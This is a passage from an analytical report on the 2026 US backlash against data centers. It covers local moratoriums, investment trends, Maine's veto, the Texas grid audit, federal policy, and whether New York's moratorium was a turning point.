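| October 7 | Nearly 500 | Moratoriums and bans passed | ABC 10 News |

The July count in this table is less than a tenth of the September one mainly because the counters used different methods, so the table doesn't show a trend. Reports on the same tracker can also disagree. Deseret News (2026) said the tracker showed 69 jurisdictions with active moratoriums in April, but the breakdown in Tom's Hardware suggests that some of the 69 were only proposed or had expired. The true number by October was probably in the hundreds, because the two largest counts are both in the hundreds and counters can easily miss small towns.

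Most of these measures have stopped little construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 GW, about 6 percent of the 38 GW expected to come online in 2027. The 38 GW may be too high, since Goldman Sachs forecasts that U.S. data center demand will grow by an average of 17.5 GW a year, but the delayed capacity is still just 13 percent of 17.5 GW.

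This doesn't contradict Data Center Watch's count, which also includes projects that opponents held up through lawsuits, permit refusals and pressure on the developer. Many moratoriums pass in places where no one has proposed a data center, so they affect no project at the time. Independence County, Arkansas, for example, adopted a moratorium through 2031 with no specific project proposed (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026). Most bans are also in metropolitan areas, while two-thirds of new data centers are going elsewhere (Tilton, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, 2026). A ban might still discourage developers from applying, which wouldn't show up in a list of delayed projects.

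States have considered many bills but passed few moratoriums. Legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, according to Data Center Watch. By June 8, 14 states had considered a moratorium, and by August at least 15 had. Only the legislatures of Maine and New York appear to have passed one. TechSpot counted 30 statehouses with measures on data centers' locations, electricity or water in the second quarter, but that figure includes proposals as well as laws.

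Developers are also challenging local restrictions in court and have won some early victories, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. Hill County, Texas, repealed its moratorium after one of these lawsuits.

### Is the country building fewer data centers?

Measured by investment, the movement is not winning. Companies invested $49.3 billion in U.S. data centers in the second quarter of 2026, 22 percent more than a year earlier, according to Industrial Info Resources. Four of the largest companies expected to spend about $710 billion over the year, nearly double their 2025 spending. The $710 billion must include spending that the quarterly figure leaves out, since $49.3 billion a quarter is less than $200 billion a year.

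Developers plan to start building 2,441 data centers between 2026 and 2028, at a cost of $2.48 trillion. Data Center Watch listed $198 billion in projects as blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026, or about 8 percent of that cost, assuming it didn't count any project in both quarters. Developers may still build many of the delayed projects, and they will probably abandon some of the 2,441 for reasons unrelated to protests.

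Dollar values are also a poor guide to how much computing capacity opponents have held up. The Powhatan project would cost $10 billion per gigawatt, and Stream's project in Genesee County almost $39 billion, perhaps because only one of the estimates includes servers. At those rates, the $130 billion from early 2026 could represent about 3 to 13 GW.

About 700 data centers were under construction in the spring and 3,000 were already operating, according to Deseret News. The real estate company CBRE reported record construction in the first half of the year (Vincent, 2026, *CBRE*). Only 1.4 percent of capacity in the main markets was vacant. In late November, customers around the world were still taking new capacity as soon as it was built (Cawley, 2026, *AI data centers are taking over new capacity*).

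Companies might have built even more without the opposition. Low vacancy means demand is outrunning supply, and CBRE now lists local approvals as a constraint, along with power and fiber-optic connections. So the movement may be slowing growth, but the country is still adding data centers quickly.

### Better terms

Some opponents have won changes to a project without stopping it. In Henrico County, Virginia, DC Blox withdrew a plan for up to 195,000 square feet after residents and county staff raised concerns about noise and appearance. It returned in 2025 with a plan one-third the size, farther from homes. In nearby King George County, a newly elected board reopened the county's agreement with Amazon and asked for better infrastructure and wider buffers. Opponents in Tucson got a promise of cooling that uses no water.

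Opponents have also helped put electricity costs on the political agenda. New Jersey passed a law on data center rates. In June, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need. Residents won't know how much they have gained until the data centers are running and their electric bills arrive.

For activists who want no new data centers at all, better terms are not a victory.

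### Maine's veto

Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, LD 307, that would have paused new data centers above 20 MW for about 18 months, until November 2027, while a council studied their effects on the grid, electricity prices and the environment. The threshold was the same as in New York's Act, and the pause was six months longer than New York's.

Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24 because legislators would not exempt a redevelopment already under way at the former Androscoggin Mill in Jay. Mills said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill with the exemption, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government. Legislators tried to override the veto within days but failed.

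Opponents still made some gains in Maine, which ended tax incentives for data centers and created an advisory council to recommend statewide rules, according to Data Center Watch. So Maine will get some of the benefits of a moratorium while developers continue to build.

### The Texas audit

On August 3, Abbott told the Public Utility Commission of Texas and ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, to audit data centers seeking a connection before approving any more. ERCOT was tracking more than 1,800 projects that had requested over 474 GW, according to The Texas Tribune. That is more than five times the grid's record peak demand and about 40 times New York's queue. Roughly 90 percent of the new requests came from data centers.

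Abbott complained that the state knew too little about data centers. The commission had notified 377 companies of a survey on water and electricity use, but only 28 responded. The audit covers each developer's owners, tax breaks, cooling system, annual and peak water use, and plans to limit noise and traffic, according to the Office of the Texas Governor.

| | New York's executive order | Texas directive |
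|---|---|---|
| What the state withholds | Discretionary environmental permits | Approval to connect to the ERCOT grid |
| Which data centers | 50 MW and above | Those in ERCOT's connection process |
| What ends the pause | A study of data centers as a class | An audit of the projects |
| Deadline | None in the order, though Hochul announced up to a year | None |
| Main ways around it | A complete application before July 14 | On-site power, or a site outside ERCOT's grid, such as El Paso |

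A Texas developer might pass the audit without changing its plans if it supplied the information and met existing requirements. Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) points out that the directive doesn't make clear whether such a project could proceed or would have to wait for the other projects. It is also unclear whether the audit covers the whole queue or only Batch Zero, the first group of projects due for study.

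The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said it hoped the review would separate responsible developers from irresponsible ones. Critics thought the directive was too weak. Sid Miller, the Republican agriculture commissioner, called it "all hat and no cattle," and the Democratic candidate for governor, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause "could be for one day."

The immediate effect was larger, because ERCOT postponed the Batch Zero study and did not issue the project classifications scheduled for August 7. It planned to ask the commission on August 20 for an exception to its rules. Abbott had therefore delayed a study that RCM Hill sued Hill County partly to be included in.

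Later that month, *Data Center Backlash Brings Thousands of Projects to a Screeching Halt* (Perrotta, 2026) described politicians limiting or pausing data centers. The "thousands" in the headline can be right only if it includes requests in a queue like ERCOT's. The Texas Tribune could identify only 248 planned data centers in Texas, and Data Center Watch counted 120 projects blocked or delayed nationwide in the first half of the year.

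In September, Texas penalized companies for not complying with water reporting rules, according to Urbano (2026) in the industry newsletter *Data Centers*. The state does not appear to have announced by early December that the audit was finished. Hinojosa takes office as governor in January, so she may decide what happens to it. The commission's chair has asked legislators for more authority over the industry.

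### The federal government

President Trump wants the country to build data centers rapidly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026), and he attacked Hochul's pause. DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say* reports that federal officials were considering 35 such developments, including 17 campuses. Building on federal land might let developers avoid some local approvals, but they would still need power and water.

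The White House has little direct control over most other projects because local authorities make most permitting decisions. Its main response to complaints about electricity bills has been the voluntary pledge that technology companies signed in March.

The national moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed has not become law. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but they disagree about a moratorium, and Trump would almost certainly veto one. For at least the next two years, opponents of data centers are therefore more likely to make progress in states, counties and towns than in Congress.

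### Testing the turning-point claim

If New York's vote was a turning point, restrictions should have spread faster after June 4 than the earlier trend would suggest. Officials elsewhere might also have cited New York when they adopted their own restrictions.

Moratoriums were already increasing rapidly before New York's vote. Bommarito's inventory shows very few through 2023, faster growth in 2025, and a surge in early 2026. One tracker added 14 between March and April. A week before the vote, States Newsroom's *More cities are pressing pause on data centers as local backlash grows* (2026) reported that cities and counties across the country had recently blocked planned data centers. By then, public opinion had also turned against data centers.

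Local governments kept restricting data centers in the 40 days between the vote and Hochul's order. Seattle adopted its moratorium on June 9 and Box Elder County on June 10. On June 16, San Marcos banned data centers and Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month moratorium on June 30. New York's vote can't have prompted all of these measures. Seattle officials, for example, had been drafting theirs since the spring.

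A rough calculation suggests that local governments did not adopt bans and moratoriums much faster after June than in the first half of 2026. They had adopted more than 300 since 2023 by the end of June, the vast majority in 2026, according to *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026). If all 300 had come in 2026, the average would be about 12 a week. Going from 300 to nearly 500 by October 7 would take about 14 a week. The two counts may not be comparable. Adoptions were also accelerating in the spring, so the weekly number in June was probably already above 12.

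The reasons officials gave were mostly local. Superior acted after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in a neighboring city. Harpersville, Alabama, acted because developers had approached nearby communities, and Independence County was worried about its water supply. In California, cities and counties passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans between June and late October. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) links these measures to the slow pace of state regulation. None of these accounts gives New York as a reason. The city council in Jefferson, Texas, passed a resolution against data centers a week after Abbott's directive, so a state's action may encourage its own towns.

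New York had a better chance of influencing other states, but few followed it. Aton (2026) wrote in *Coming to a county near you* on August 5 that governors and legislators had been "iffy" about copying New York's moratorium, while cities and counties took the lead. New Jersey, Maryland and Massachusetts chose other kinds of rules.

Texas is the state most likely to have been influenced by New York, because Abbott acted 20 days after Hochul. Her order may have made a pause seem less extreme. But Abbott cited the size of the Texas queue and the companies' failure to answer the survey, though a Republican governor had little to gain by crediting Hochul. He was also running for reelection against a Democrat who wanted a moratorium.

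Several other changes could explain why restrictions kept spreading. Residential electricity prices had risen 15 percent in Utah and 14 percent in Illinois as of June, according to the Miami Herald, and many people blamed data centers whether or not they were responsible. Developers were proposing projects in more places, and candidates were campaigning on the issue. DCD's *NBC exit poll* reports that 56 percent of voters called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though voters can say that about many issues at once.

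The election seems to have given local officials another reason to act. By November 4, voters had supported tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided that year (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Five days later, Edmond, Oklahoma, unanimously extended its moratorium to June 30, 2027. But both Edmond and Memphis, which was working on permanent rules, had paused data centers before the election.

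The vote probably mattered most in New York. Hochul had called data centers a local decision in May, but after the Legislature passed the Act, she ordered a moratorium that Brown (2026) describes in *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium* as the first statewide ban. She might have acted anyway as the election approached, but the bill gave her a specific demand to answer.

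New York was the first state to pause data centers partly by luck. Maine would probably have done it first if its legislators had exempted the mill in Jay.

Data Center Watch argued in July that New York marked a shift from local land-use disputes to statewide policy. That may turn out to be right. Most legislatures had finished their sessions when Hochul signed her order, so they have had little chance to copy it. In October a Virginia state senator proposed a three-year moratorium, according to DCD. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, so a moratorium there would slow construction far more than New York's pause has.
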